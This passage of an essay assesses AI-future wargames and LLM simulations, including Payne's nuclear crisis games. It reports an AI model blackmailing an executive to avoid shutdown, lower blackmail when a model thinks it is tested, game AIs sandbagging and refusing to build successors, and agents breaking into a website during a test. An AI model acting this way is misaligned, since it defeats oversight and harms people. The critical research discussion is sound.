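
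A few days later, OpenAI made the decision that most resembles the one no team in the 43-game study would make, which was to hold back a system over imminent safety concerns. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the company had abandoned the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests. A reader of the study who had predicted that no developer would make such a decision would have been wrong.

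But GPT-6.1 Astra was a product, whereas the final deployment in *Intelligence Rising* transforms society irreversibly. OpenAI had begun releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so it still had a model to sell. In the two-developer example, the penalty for losing the race was 50 points, and a cautious player who expected the rival to hurry did better by hurrying too. If the penalty is less than 25 points and nothing else changes, the same player should wait whatever the rival does. At exactly 25, waiting against a hurrying rival gives −0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 200 = −77.5, the same as hurrying. A company could therefore sensibly shelve one model in October and still race for a system that it believed would decide everything.

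The timescales also differ. A two-week pause would take up about 2% of a turn in *Intelligence Rising*. If a team's players had imagined such a pause, the facilitator would probably not have recorded it, and the record would have shown that their company never paused.

Real developers had also seen things go wrong. Several of the pauses followed public incidents, and the decision about GPT-6.1 followed a failure in a test. In the game, a team facing the final roll may have had no accident. Designers could test whether this matters by giving teams a small, embarrassing accident two turns before the end. If those teams waited more often, the original result would be better explained by the absence of warnings than by the strength of the race.

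Anthropic's conduct in particular shows how hard it is to score such comparisons. In March, someone checking the games against real events would have counted the company's weaker pledge as a success for the facilitators, but in September they might have counted its pause as a failure.

### The agreements of 2026

Two agreements in September 2026 invite comparison with the treaties in *Intelligence Rising*, which were rare and usually broken.

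After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese statement called an AI dialogue. The next exchange is due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that has no legal force. Its contents include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

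Neither agreement is the kind of treaty that the players found so difficult, because a company or government can keep either one without slowing down. The facilitators thought the best outcomes came from years of building trust, followed by treaties with strict verification. A supporter of the games could call the dialogue the beginning of this process, while a sceptic of treaties could call it an easy substitute. Nobody can know yet which is right. In early October, Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) that Jay Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", but his appointment does not show whether the companies will keep their promises.

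Some details fit the games badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players rarely prioritized auditing AI companies, yet outside auditors are central to the accord. A Republican president's arrival usually damaged trust between states in the games, but the real Republican president who replaced a Democrat agreed to the dialogue with China less than two years after taking office, within a single turn of the game. These are only two cases among many possible ones, though, and they do not refute a pattern that the facilitators described only as usual.

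### The trouble with choosing comparisons afterwards

With enough games and enough events, anyone can find a game that matches an event. The Sigma games are famous because their warnings about Vietnam came true. The title of Schneider and Ganz (2024), *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, makes this clear. People have less reason to write about a game that predicted a crisis that never happened. To judge how well games predict events, a researcher would need to count the failed predictions too.

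Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, reviewed a sample of declassified military games and concluded that many contained major errors, and that current games about future wars probably do too. He still considers such games invaluable for training and planning. His view makes sense if a game can be useful without being right, but the errors are still a problem for anyone who relies on the results as evidence.

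An easier check is to play out a past event. Small Wars Journal's *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming* suggests using a historical battle and comparing the result with what happened. If they match, the game's simplified world has some validity, though some of its assumptions may still be wrong. Designers of AI games could give players the position of a company that has just discovered, as OpenAI did in July 2026, that its agents attacked somebody. However, players may remember what the company did, and the designers, who also know, can adjust the rules until the game produces the same result.

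### A test against forecasters

Predicting events that have not happened yet avoids both problems. But Lin-Greenberg and his co-authors advise designers to aim for "realism, not prediction", and think games are better at explaining why an outcome occurred. Tecott finds this hard to reconcile with their hope of using games to test theories. She argues that if a game reveals what causes people to act in a certain way, it should also improve predictions of how they will act, at least probabilistic ones. Small Wars Journal suggests that a lack of predictive success may be why wargaming gets less respect than its supporters would like.

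A test for AI games might work as follows:

1. *An independent group writes the questions.* Each needs a deadline and a clear way to settle it. An example is whether any of five named developers will publicly postpone a planned release by at least 30 days for safety reasons before July 2027.
2. *Designers say what would count as the same event in their game.* They have to do this before anyone plays. Otherwise, they could decide later whether a two-week pause in training counts as a delay.
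3. *Several teams of facilitators run the game many times.* Play starts from the present and each turn covers a month or two, so that short pauses are visible. The share of sessions in which the event occurs becomes the game's forecast.
4. *Other people forecast the same events without playing.* These should include experienced forecasters with the same background material. The designers should also write down their own forecasts before the first session.
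5. *Everyone registers their forecasts publicly.* When the deadline passes, the independent group scores them all.

Letchford and colleagues have shown that the third step is possible for a simpler game. They designed SIGNAL as an experiment. They assign players to different versions at random and record players' actions in a form that computers can analyse. Thousands of people have played it, in hundreds of games. By contrast, they write, people almost never repeat discussion-based wargames with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions. They also try not to hint at what they expect players to do, unlike a facilitator who offers each team a chance to break a treaty. This control required a simpler game world, and they admit that it made the game less realistic.

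The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the developer in a game postpones a release in 2 of 20 sessions, which gives a forecast of 10%, while forecasters who have not played say 40%. If no real developer postpones a release, the game's forecast scores 0.01 and the forecasters' scores 0.16. If one does, the game's forecast scores 0.81 and the forecasters' scores 0.36.

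One question therefore gives very little evidence about whether the game or the forecasters are more accurate. If the game's 10% were right for every such question and the forecasters always said 40%, it would still take about 32 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the game was better. Questions about the same few companies in the same year are not independent, because a single bad accident could change the answers to most of them. The game's forecast is also uncertain, since two delays in 20 sessions are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 32%.

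The organisers would need a rule for events that never occur in play. If they took the result of *Intelligence Rising* literally, they would forecast a zero chance that a developer delays, and a single real delay would give that forecast the worst possible score. A simple fix is to add two imaginary sessions to the count, one with a delay and one without. Even if all 43 games had reached that decision, this would raise the forecast from zero to 1 in 45, or about 2%.

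Ordinary forecasters set a standard that games could beat. In a 2022 tournament that Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite, experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on every question due to be settled by 2025. But those questions were about technology, and forecasters may do better at predicting what companies and governments will do.

The comparison with the forecasts the designers made before anyone played would be the most revealing. If the game were no more accurate than those forecasts, the players would have added nothing to the prediction, as sceptics suspect. If it were more accurate than both the designers and the outside forecasters, the players must have contributed something that neither group had foreseen. It would then matter much less that the players were students, or that none of them had ever run a company.

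## Can a person or a language model play the AI?

Researchers can compare a student who plays a chief executive with real chief executives, but they can't make that comparison for someone who plays an AI more capable than any human, because no such system exists yet. *Intelligence Rising* avoids the problem by having nobody play the AI, but the AI Futures exercise needs somebody in that role.

Adler knew he could not match the AI he was playing. He thought his plans were "probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up", and his character was supposed to become smarter than him before long. A real system might also run thousands of copies of itself and negotiate with every ministry at once, while Adler was one person with thirty minutes a round.

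A person also brings human motives to the role. Adler's dice roll determined that his AI would put its own preservation ahead of humanity's good, but not what would count as preservation for a program that its owner can copy, pause and restart. A human player will probably imagine something like the fear of death. Players also want to win and to avoid looking foolish, and many have seen films in which a machine turns on its makers. A real AI's goals might be stranger than any a designer would think to put on a dice table.

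A facilitator can make up for a player's limited ability by ruling generously on the AI's moves, but the result then depends on how powerful the facilitator thinks AI will be. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account of a game in Washington based on *AI 2027*, describes an ending that depended on such a judgement. The AI openly went rogue, and the players took a few months to shut it down worldwide. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost, because they expected it to find a way to expand its power through manipulation, hacking or "something we'd never even think of".

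Schelling's theorem implies that no player could have listed such moves. The players assumed the AI would find them anyway, so it won without anyone having to make them. They may have been right, but they based that result on their beliefs about superintelligence. They learned more from their own mistake of unplugging every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one, then acting as if they had plenty of time to build better ones. Players can notice a mistake like that without knowing how a superintelligence would think.

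### Reports from the AI's seat

Participants in other sessions tell stories about AIs that surprised the group. In one session, every AI was misaligned, and the AIs refused to build much more capable successors because they doubted they could control them, which was the problem their own developers had faced. Online commenters doubted that real AIs would hold back for long. An AI that refuses may fear that another company's AI will go ahead anyway, which is the excuse human developers use. An AI slightly cleverer than its makers might also find a way to control its successor, and then it would have no reason to refuse.

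In another session, the Western AI was aligned, meaning it had the goals its developers intended, but the other players did not know this. Whenever the Western governments tried to get it to show what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. The horrified players concluded that it was misaligned. After the game, the AI's player explained that the AI had been "ensuring a smooth transition to a post-AGI world".

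In a third game, the American government took over the AI's developer. The AI was willing to sabotage China's progress but refused to make AI more powerful until people it trusted were in charge.

In these games, the other players learned very little from an AI's refusal to work. An aligned AI may slow down to protect people, while a misaligned one may do so to protect itself from its successor. The two developers in the earlier example had a similar difficulty, because a cautious developer and a reckless one would make the same promise. Players could look for a request that only one kind of AI would object to, such as agreeing to let a new system replace it. An AI like Adler's would object to that. Even this test could mislead them, though, because an aligned AI might also object if it distrusted whoever was giving the order, as in the third game.

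These are anecdotes that players told in online comments. People are more likely to repeat a story about an AI that went on strike than one about an AI that did as it was told, and without a count of both, nobody can say what is typical. A strike is also a very human idea, so the stories are better evidence about the other players than about AI. Those players had to interpret an ambiguous act by someone whose goals they could not see. They quickly became suspicious of an AI that meant them well, and a government facing a real system might do the same.

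The best-known precedent dates from 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, played a confined AI in private text conversations and persuaded two volunteers to let it out.

### *The Treacherous Turn*

Another way to make up for one person's limits is to have several people play the AI together. In *The Treacherous Turn*, a tabletop role-playing game, all the players jointly act as a single misaligned AI, while a game master plays the humans who try to stop it. The name refers to the moment when an AI that has been scheming in secret acts against people. The game began as a training-camp project mentored by Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo (2023) announced it in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*

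According to The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads*, beginners start with a scenario called "A Game Called Reality". The players act as an AI built to play games, which scores points in its new game for expressions of human happiness. The AI starts in confinement, with expertise in the physical world, how agents behave and how to acquire knowledge. It has no expertise in computing, although many of its obstacles are digital. *AI takeover tabletop RPG* describes the version that the designers sent out for testing, in which the AI worked in a nursing home and could see what looked like a much larger game world outside.

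The scoring rule, unlike the dice in the AI Futures exercise, lets players discover for themselves how a well-meant instruction might lead an AI to act against the people it was supposed to please. Adler's AI had an obviously dangerous goal, whereas happiness sounds harmless. But a group that wants more points soon has to ask whether a smile counts if the person did not want to smile.

The players' success rate is weak evidence of how easily a real AI could take over, because one game master has to think of everything the humans might do, and the beginners' scenario rewards outlandish plans and makes progress easy. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* recommends the game as a way to examine AI safety from a hostile AI's point of view. When a reader reported that this had put somebody off, one of the people who worked on the game replied that they had optimised it "approximately 100%" for fun,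 because nobody would learn from a dull game. In this person's view, realism mattered mainly because it made the game more enjoyable.

### Snow Globe

A language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write plausible continuations. In most experiments so far, models have played human leaders and managers, even though a model, being an AI, might seem a better choice than a person for the AI's role. The researchers wanted to know whether models could replace human players.

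Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe a system called Snow Globe that can run a free-form game without any people. They built it at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a company that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. A turn works as follows:

1. *The program gives each player the story so far.* Players can have different, incomplete versions, which allows for secret positions.
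2. *Each player says what it will do.* The model reads the story and a short "persona", a description of the character's outlook, then answers in ordinary prose.
3. *Teams combine their answers.* One member acts as leader and turns the others' suggestions into a single plan.
4. *A "control" model adjudicates.* It weaves all the plans into an account of what happens over the next month, for instance. The instruction "Include unexpected consequences" makes it add events that nobody ordered, as RAND's "nature" team did in the 1950s.

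People can take over any of these jobs. Hogan and Brennen point out that language models' tendency to make things up, a serious fault in most uses, lets them invent a plan or a riot.

In one of the two example games, a company's chess-playing robot has broken the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. A language model can simulate the game in less than a minute, while people may need twenty minutes or more to play it. Playing the company's managers, the model apologises to the family, offers to support the child's treatment, investigates and promises a recall if it finds a fault. When employees complain that they learned about the accident online, it offers them regular open forums. These answers are sensible, but the managers never mention a budget, a lawyer or a director who would rather keep quiet. Real companies have all of these, and they probably cause much of what goes wrong after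 an accident.

In the other game, two invented nuclear-armed countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, both want the province of Tyriana. Hogan and Brennen gave each leader either a "dove" persona, which put avoiding war first, or a "hawk" persona, which put national aims first. They ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, four runs where only Crimsonia's leader was a hawk, and 14 runs with two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but 14 is clearly higher.

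This shows that a model can follow the instructions in a persona, but not that it can portray a leader. The designers had built in much of the result by instructing the hawks to pursue their aims even if that required a war. Hogan and Brennen themselves warned against trusting the raw probabilities too much.

American intelligence officers have since tried working with the system. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes an April 2025 game in which six people responded to a geopolitical crisis with the help of AI assistants. They could choose among six personas, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a strategist. The organisers wanted to give officers a safe place to practise with such assistants and to learn how people and AI work together, so the game was more an experiment than a training course.

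Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Schelling claimed the same benefit for human opponents. But three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so probably only four of the six people answered, and they did not say whether the new ideas were any good. An earlier trial showed that the choice of model also matters. Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomacy even when its persona called for something else.

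### Models and national security experts

The most direct way to test whether models can stand in for people is to give both the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams and with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the game, an American carrier group meets many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the president on how to respond and how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team advises again. Across the two rounds, teams can choose from 21 actions. For the comparison, a single model simulated a whole team of six by writing out their discussion and decision.

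GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less. These counts may overstate the similarity, because a match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could easily have missed a small one.

The models also differed from each other. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to fire on the Chinese boats, and it became more likely to do so when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

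Lamparth and colleagues complained of a "farcical harmony" among the players in the imagined discussions, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions. This finding is compatible with Hogan and Brennen's results, although they presented their hawks and doves as evidence against it. Their personas specified each leader's aims, and even whether a war was acceptable. Lamparth and colleagues described what the players were like and left the model to work out how such people would handle a president's orders, which is much harder.

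*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another early experiment that worried researchers, in which five models played eight countries over 14 imaginary days, choosing from 27 possible actions. All the models escalated at first, even from a neutral start. In a separate comparison across 400 scenarios, a small version of Llama 3.1 escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so questions about how "AI" behaves in a crisis need to specify the model and its instructions.

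### Kenneth Payne's nuclear crises

The fullest recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

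On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its real action, without seeing the opponent's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as descriptions without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a dangerous action with a worse one, and told only the model whose action it had replaced that this was an accident.

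No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7% of decisions. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six out of eight. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to just above a threat of all-out nuclear attack.

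News reports disagreed about how bad this was. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) is about threats, while Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrote that at least one side chose to use tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne gives 95% both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical use. Both can be true, since 95% is 20 of the 21 games and the study's other figures are consistent with each. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the program's accidents escalated its choices, and Gemini was the only model to choose it deliberately.

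The rules gave the models a strong reason to escalate. After each turn, the side that had acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who made a concession to an aggressive rival would normally lose ground and get nothing back. The models' failure to make concessions is therefore much like the players' failure to delay in *Intelligence Rising*, because the designers of both games made restrained players likely to lose.

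The rules cannot fully explain the models' behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, so the game did allow peace. Models with the same rules and information also behaved very differently from one another.

The script explains some of the behaviour that Payne describes as personality. He calls Gemini "the madman" because it claimed to use its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. But the profile of one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Claude used similar language when it played him. In one scenario, the rising power's opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style. This is a fair defence of the differences he found between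 models, but it does not show how any of them would act with a calmer script. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so he could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

In his own summary, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) stresses that he wanted to know why the models acted as they did. They wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Each model had to write its assessment before choosing an action, so the assessment could influence the choice, but it did not always do so. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its opponents were exploiting its restraint, yet it stayed restrained. A model's explanation can suggest possible causes, but testing them requires changing the rules or the script and seeing whether the choices change.

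Several explanations for the escalation remain open. The nuclear policy expert Tong Zhao suggested to Jacobs that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all Payne's games were in English, and asks whether models could be more restrained in another language because of its cultural associations. League and Dawson ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they argue that nobody yet knows the answer.

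No people played Payne's game, so it is hard to say whether the models were unusually aggressive. The American officials whose games Pauly studied were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but they played under different rules, with colleagues watching. If officials played Payne's game and also refused to make concessions, the scoring would be the likely cause. Researchers could also have the models play a version in which a concession sometimes brings a settlement that both sides prefer.

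Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. The politeness of the managers in the chess robot game supports her argument. Contact Energy's role-play was informative because its players seemed unreasonable, and a model that writes what a typical manager would say may leave out such behavior.

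### Stories that force a choice

Some researchers use games to study the language model itself. They write a story in which the model is an AI with a job, give it a reason to do harm, and see what it does. This is the closest anyone has come to having an AI play the AI, because the model doesn't have to imitate anybody.

Anthropic published the best-known example in 2025, in a study of what it called agentic misalignment. The study placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies. In one story, a model that handles a company's email reads that an executive will shut it down at five that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown, argue against it, or threaten to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and most of the leading models from other developers did so in a large majority of runs.

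Critics called the options contrived. The emails gave the model a motive, leverage and a deadline, but little else that might work. Real employees would have colleagues to consult and many ordinary alternatives. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may also recognise the plot and continue the story, which would show what it knows about fiction more than what it would do at work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately limited the options, and said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

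Its defenders reply that such tests are meant to show whether a model would ever act harmfully, and that rare situations occur often when a system has enough users. If one task in a million offered such a temptation and a model handled ten million tasks a day, it would face about ten a day. Anthropic also ran a version with no threat of replacement and no conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and blackmail almost disappeared, so the affair alone did not prompt it. This result does not fully answer the point about thrillers, since a novelist would also give the blackmailer a motive.

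The defenders are right that one harmful choice shows that a model can make it. But the 96% figure applies to a story in which the designers had ruled out almost every other option, so it does not show how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Forced choices have the same limitation when people play.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also notice that the story is a test. In another version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test.

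The gap does not prove that recognising a test makes the model behave better, because the same line of reasoning could lead it both to doubt the story and reject blackmail. But if it does, comparisons between models could be badly distorted. Suppose an older model thinks it is being tested in 10% of runs and a newer one in 90%, and both otherwise behave like Claude Opus 4. The older model would blackmail someone in about 50% of runs (0.1 × 6.5 + 0.9 × 55.1) and the newer one in about 11% (0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1). The newer model would look far safer, even though both would be equally likely to blackmail someone when they believed the situation was real.

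Recognizing a scenario as fiction could also make a model behave worse, because it may play the villain the designers seem to want, as human players sometimes do. People use nuclear weapons without much thought in board games, and Payne's models may have done the same, since leaders named President Alpha and Premier Beta were a strong sign that nobody would die.

Researchers can make their stories more convincing, but a capable model may still notice details they missed. They can also look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, although it may recognise one without writing that down. The best check is to compare the model's choices in stories with records of what it does in real use.

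### What a model's choice is evidence of

A model's choice in a game is mainly evidence about how that model behaves with those instructions and under those rules. Running the game a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of how the model plays it, but doesn't show that a human leader would play the same way. To support claims about human leaders, researchers would need to show that people make similar choices in the same game. Lamparth and colleagues found that they did for some actions but not others.

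Even so, models could make human games more useful. Testing even one rule change with people takes many sessions. A system like Snow Globe could try dozens of changes in an afternoon, and designers could then use their sessions with people to test the ones that seem to matter. The simulations would miss some changes that matter only to people, so a change that makes no difference in a simulation may still be worth testing with human players.

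A game gives the strongest evidence about AI systems when it closely resembles a job the model already does. A model that reads email in a test and also reads email for real companies is in nearly the same position both times. Payne's results are similarly relevant to anyone who might ask one of those three models for advice in a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence about newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. They are weaker still as evidence about a future system with goals of its own, because a present-day model told to play a superintelligence, like Adler, can only write moves it can think of.

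A developer can also draw a firmer conclusion from a harmful choice than from a harmless one. If a model blackmails someone in a story, its developer knows that some circumstances can produce blackmail and can start looking for others. If the model behaves well, it may be safe, it may have recognised the test, or the story may have lacked the circumstances that would have led it to do harm. The developer should therefore treat good behaviour in a game as a reason to try harder tests and keep monitoring the model in use.

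A test can also have real effects. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, a real website. A developer who lets a model play a game with working tools has to protect outsiders from what it does, whether or not the model believes the situation is real.

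## Do players and readers come away with better judgement?

An organiser who hopes a role-play game will improve players' judgement when they return to work may have four different effects in mind, and a player can show any one of them without the others.

An official who spends an afternoon playing out an AI race may learn something, for example that thieves who copy a system's weights can run it just as its owner can. She may care more about the risks and worry about them afterwards. She may also get better at judging likelihood, so that events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. And she may act differently, perhaps by asking a developer how it protects its weights. But she could become very worried without getting any better at forecasting, or learn a lot without changing what she does.

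### What facilitators noticed

For AI games, the published evidence is almost entirely facilitators' impressions and a few players' comments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that players' beliefs sometimes changed a great deal, which the researchers had not expected. Players became more willing to discuss very powerful AI in professional settings, where the subject can seem too speculative. They learned that other people's goals can wreck a well-meant plan, and they came to see cybersecurity and computing power as more important. The facilitators also thought that playing a chief executive or a minister helped people better understand what someone in that role has to deal with.

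The facilitators formed these impressions by talking to players during and just after a game, and they ask readers to treat them only as impressions. They were also looking for effects they had designed the game to produce. They report that players often refused to believe that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. They class this as a misconception, though they concede that the players may have been right about how markets work. If those players had accepted the idea, a facilitator could easily have recorded it as learning, even if their original view was correct.

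A survey is mistaken if it counts agreement with the designers as better judgement. The first function CSER lists for the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". The game could do that for players who already overestimate the risks, which would make their judgement worse.

A proper evaluation has been promised for some time but does not seem to have been published as of October 2026. According to CSER's page, organisers survey players before and after the game, and papers "will be published shortly". Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues cited the work as forthcoming from Lara Mani and others in a 2024 preprint, and in the 2025 published version they still promised it "in due course". Mani contributed to the game's design, so an outside evaluation would be worth having even if hers is published.

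Other organisers have collected slightly more than impressions. In December 2024, Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences ran a three-hour game in which thirty students and staff played states, technology companies, an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. In interviews afterwards, players said they had come to understand views they opposed, and had compromised their morals to pursue material goals. The second remark is more interesting because it is an observation about the players' own conduct that a lecture would not have supplied. Nobody knows whether they still had that insight a week later.

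### The *World Climate* study

Researchers have studied the climate game *World Climate* much more thoroughly. Players act as delegates to the United Nations climate talks and negotiate cuts in emissions. They enter their pledges into a computer model, C-ROADS, which immediately estimates the effect on the climate. If the pledges fall short, the players can negotiate again.

Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, analysed surveys that more than 2,000 participants completed before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Scores rose on questions about what participants knew about climate change, how they felt about it, and whether they wanted to learn more and act. According to MIT Sloan's *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018), 81% of participants became more motivated to combat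 climate change. People rarely answer a survey the same way twice, so random variation alone could raise up to half the scores, but 81% is well above that.

The researchers also found that people whose sense of urgency grew tended to gain in desire to learn and intention to act, while gains in knowledge had no such connection. This is some evidence that knowing more and caring more are separate effects, and that organisers who want action should not rely on facts alone. It doesn't prove that urgency caused the intention, since someone who enjoyed the afternoon might give higher answers to both questions.

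Rooney-Varga and colleagues found equally strong gains among Americans who oppose government regulation of markets, a view that often goes with denying that people cause climate change. The gains were therefore not limited to participants who already agreed with the game's message. This should encourage designers of AI games, whose players have mostly been people already worried about AI.

Like the test of the digital *Judgment Call*, the study had no comparison group. Participants filled in the second survey soon after playing, when their enthusiasm was probably highest. They could also guess which answers the organisers would like, and it takes no effort to report an intention to act.

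Learning from AI games is also harder to measure, because nobody knows the right answers to questions such as how fast AI will advance or how long a treaty will last. C-ROADS relies on well-tested climate science, so researchers could mark answers about the causes of warming right or wrong.

### When people change their minds

Surveys can easily show that an event changed people's estimates of danger. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave the audience the same survey before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 people whose responses they could match, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

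This is a large change for one event, in the direction the book argues for, but the rise alone doesn't show whether anyone's judgement improved. The typical listener moved closer to the true risk if that risk is 75%, but further from it if it is 20%.

Randomised experiments deal with some of these problems. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two in which people worked with an AI to imagine how a distant policy risk might affect them personally. Other participants read a short account by an expert or wrote about something unrelated. The personal simulation made the risk feel closer than the expert's account did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. A typical participant in the simulation therefore felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the expert's account.

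The effect on attitudes was less dependable in the two experiments, one about science funding and the other about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's attitudes to it. Making a danger feel close may be enough to change opinions on a subject people have hardly considered, but not on one where they have already taken sides. In 2020, when *Intelligence Rising* began recruiting, AI was probably more like satellites, but it is becoming more like science funding.

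None of these studies tested whether people became better at judging likelihood. Researchers usually have to wait for events to find out, but they can immediately identify a judgement as bad if no possible future could make it right.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more likely. Every future in which a company builds a dangerous system *and* a rival steals it is also a future in which a company builds a dangerous system. But in some futures the company builds the system and nobody steals it, so the longer story is usually less likely than the shorter one.

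The loss adds up quickly. Suppose a scenario has five steps: AI learns to do research, a rival steals the system, governments fail to agree, the leading company hurries, and its AI turns out to be misaligned. Suppose also that each step has an 80% chance if the steps before it have happened. A reader who checks them one at a time will find every step likely. But the chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

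so it is about twice as likely to go wrong somewhere as to come true. With ten such steps, the chance is 11%.

People often think a scenario is more probable when it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken and bright woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

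Critics argued that many students took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, in which case their answer was reasonable. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this objection and is closer to AI scenarios. In 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would completely suspend relations. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14% and the second group's averaged 0.47%, so the more detailed event seemed over three times as likely.

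No analyst saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The invasion gave one group a reason for the break in relations, while the other group had to think of one themselves. The result is consistent with the views of both sceptics and defenders of scenarios. The story may have made a remote event seem too likely. Or the analysts without the story may have underestimated the risk because they hadn't thought of Poland, in which case a scenario would have filled a gap of the kind Schelling described. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

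People who dismiss scenarios tend to forget that a low probability for one story doesn't make its ending unlikely, because other stories may end the same way. If six mutually exclusive routes lead to a disaster and each has a 5% chance, the disaster has a 30% chance, even though anyone who predicted a particular route would probably be wrong.

People are less likely to judge a combination of events more common than one of those events alone when they are asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second. When other people were asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. In a debrief, a facilitator could ask players to imagine 100 versions of the next ten years and say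 in how many the game's ending happens.

### Several stories instead of one

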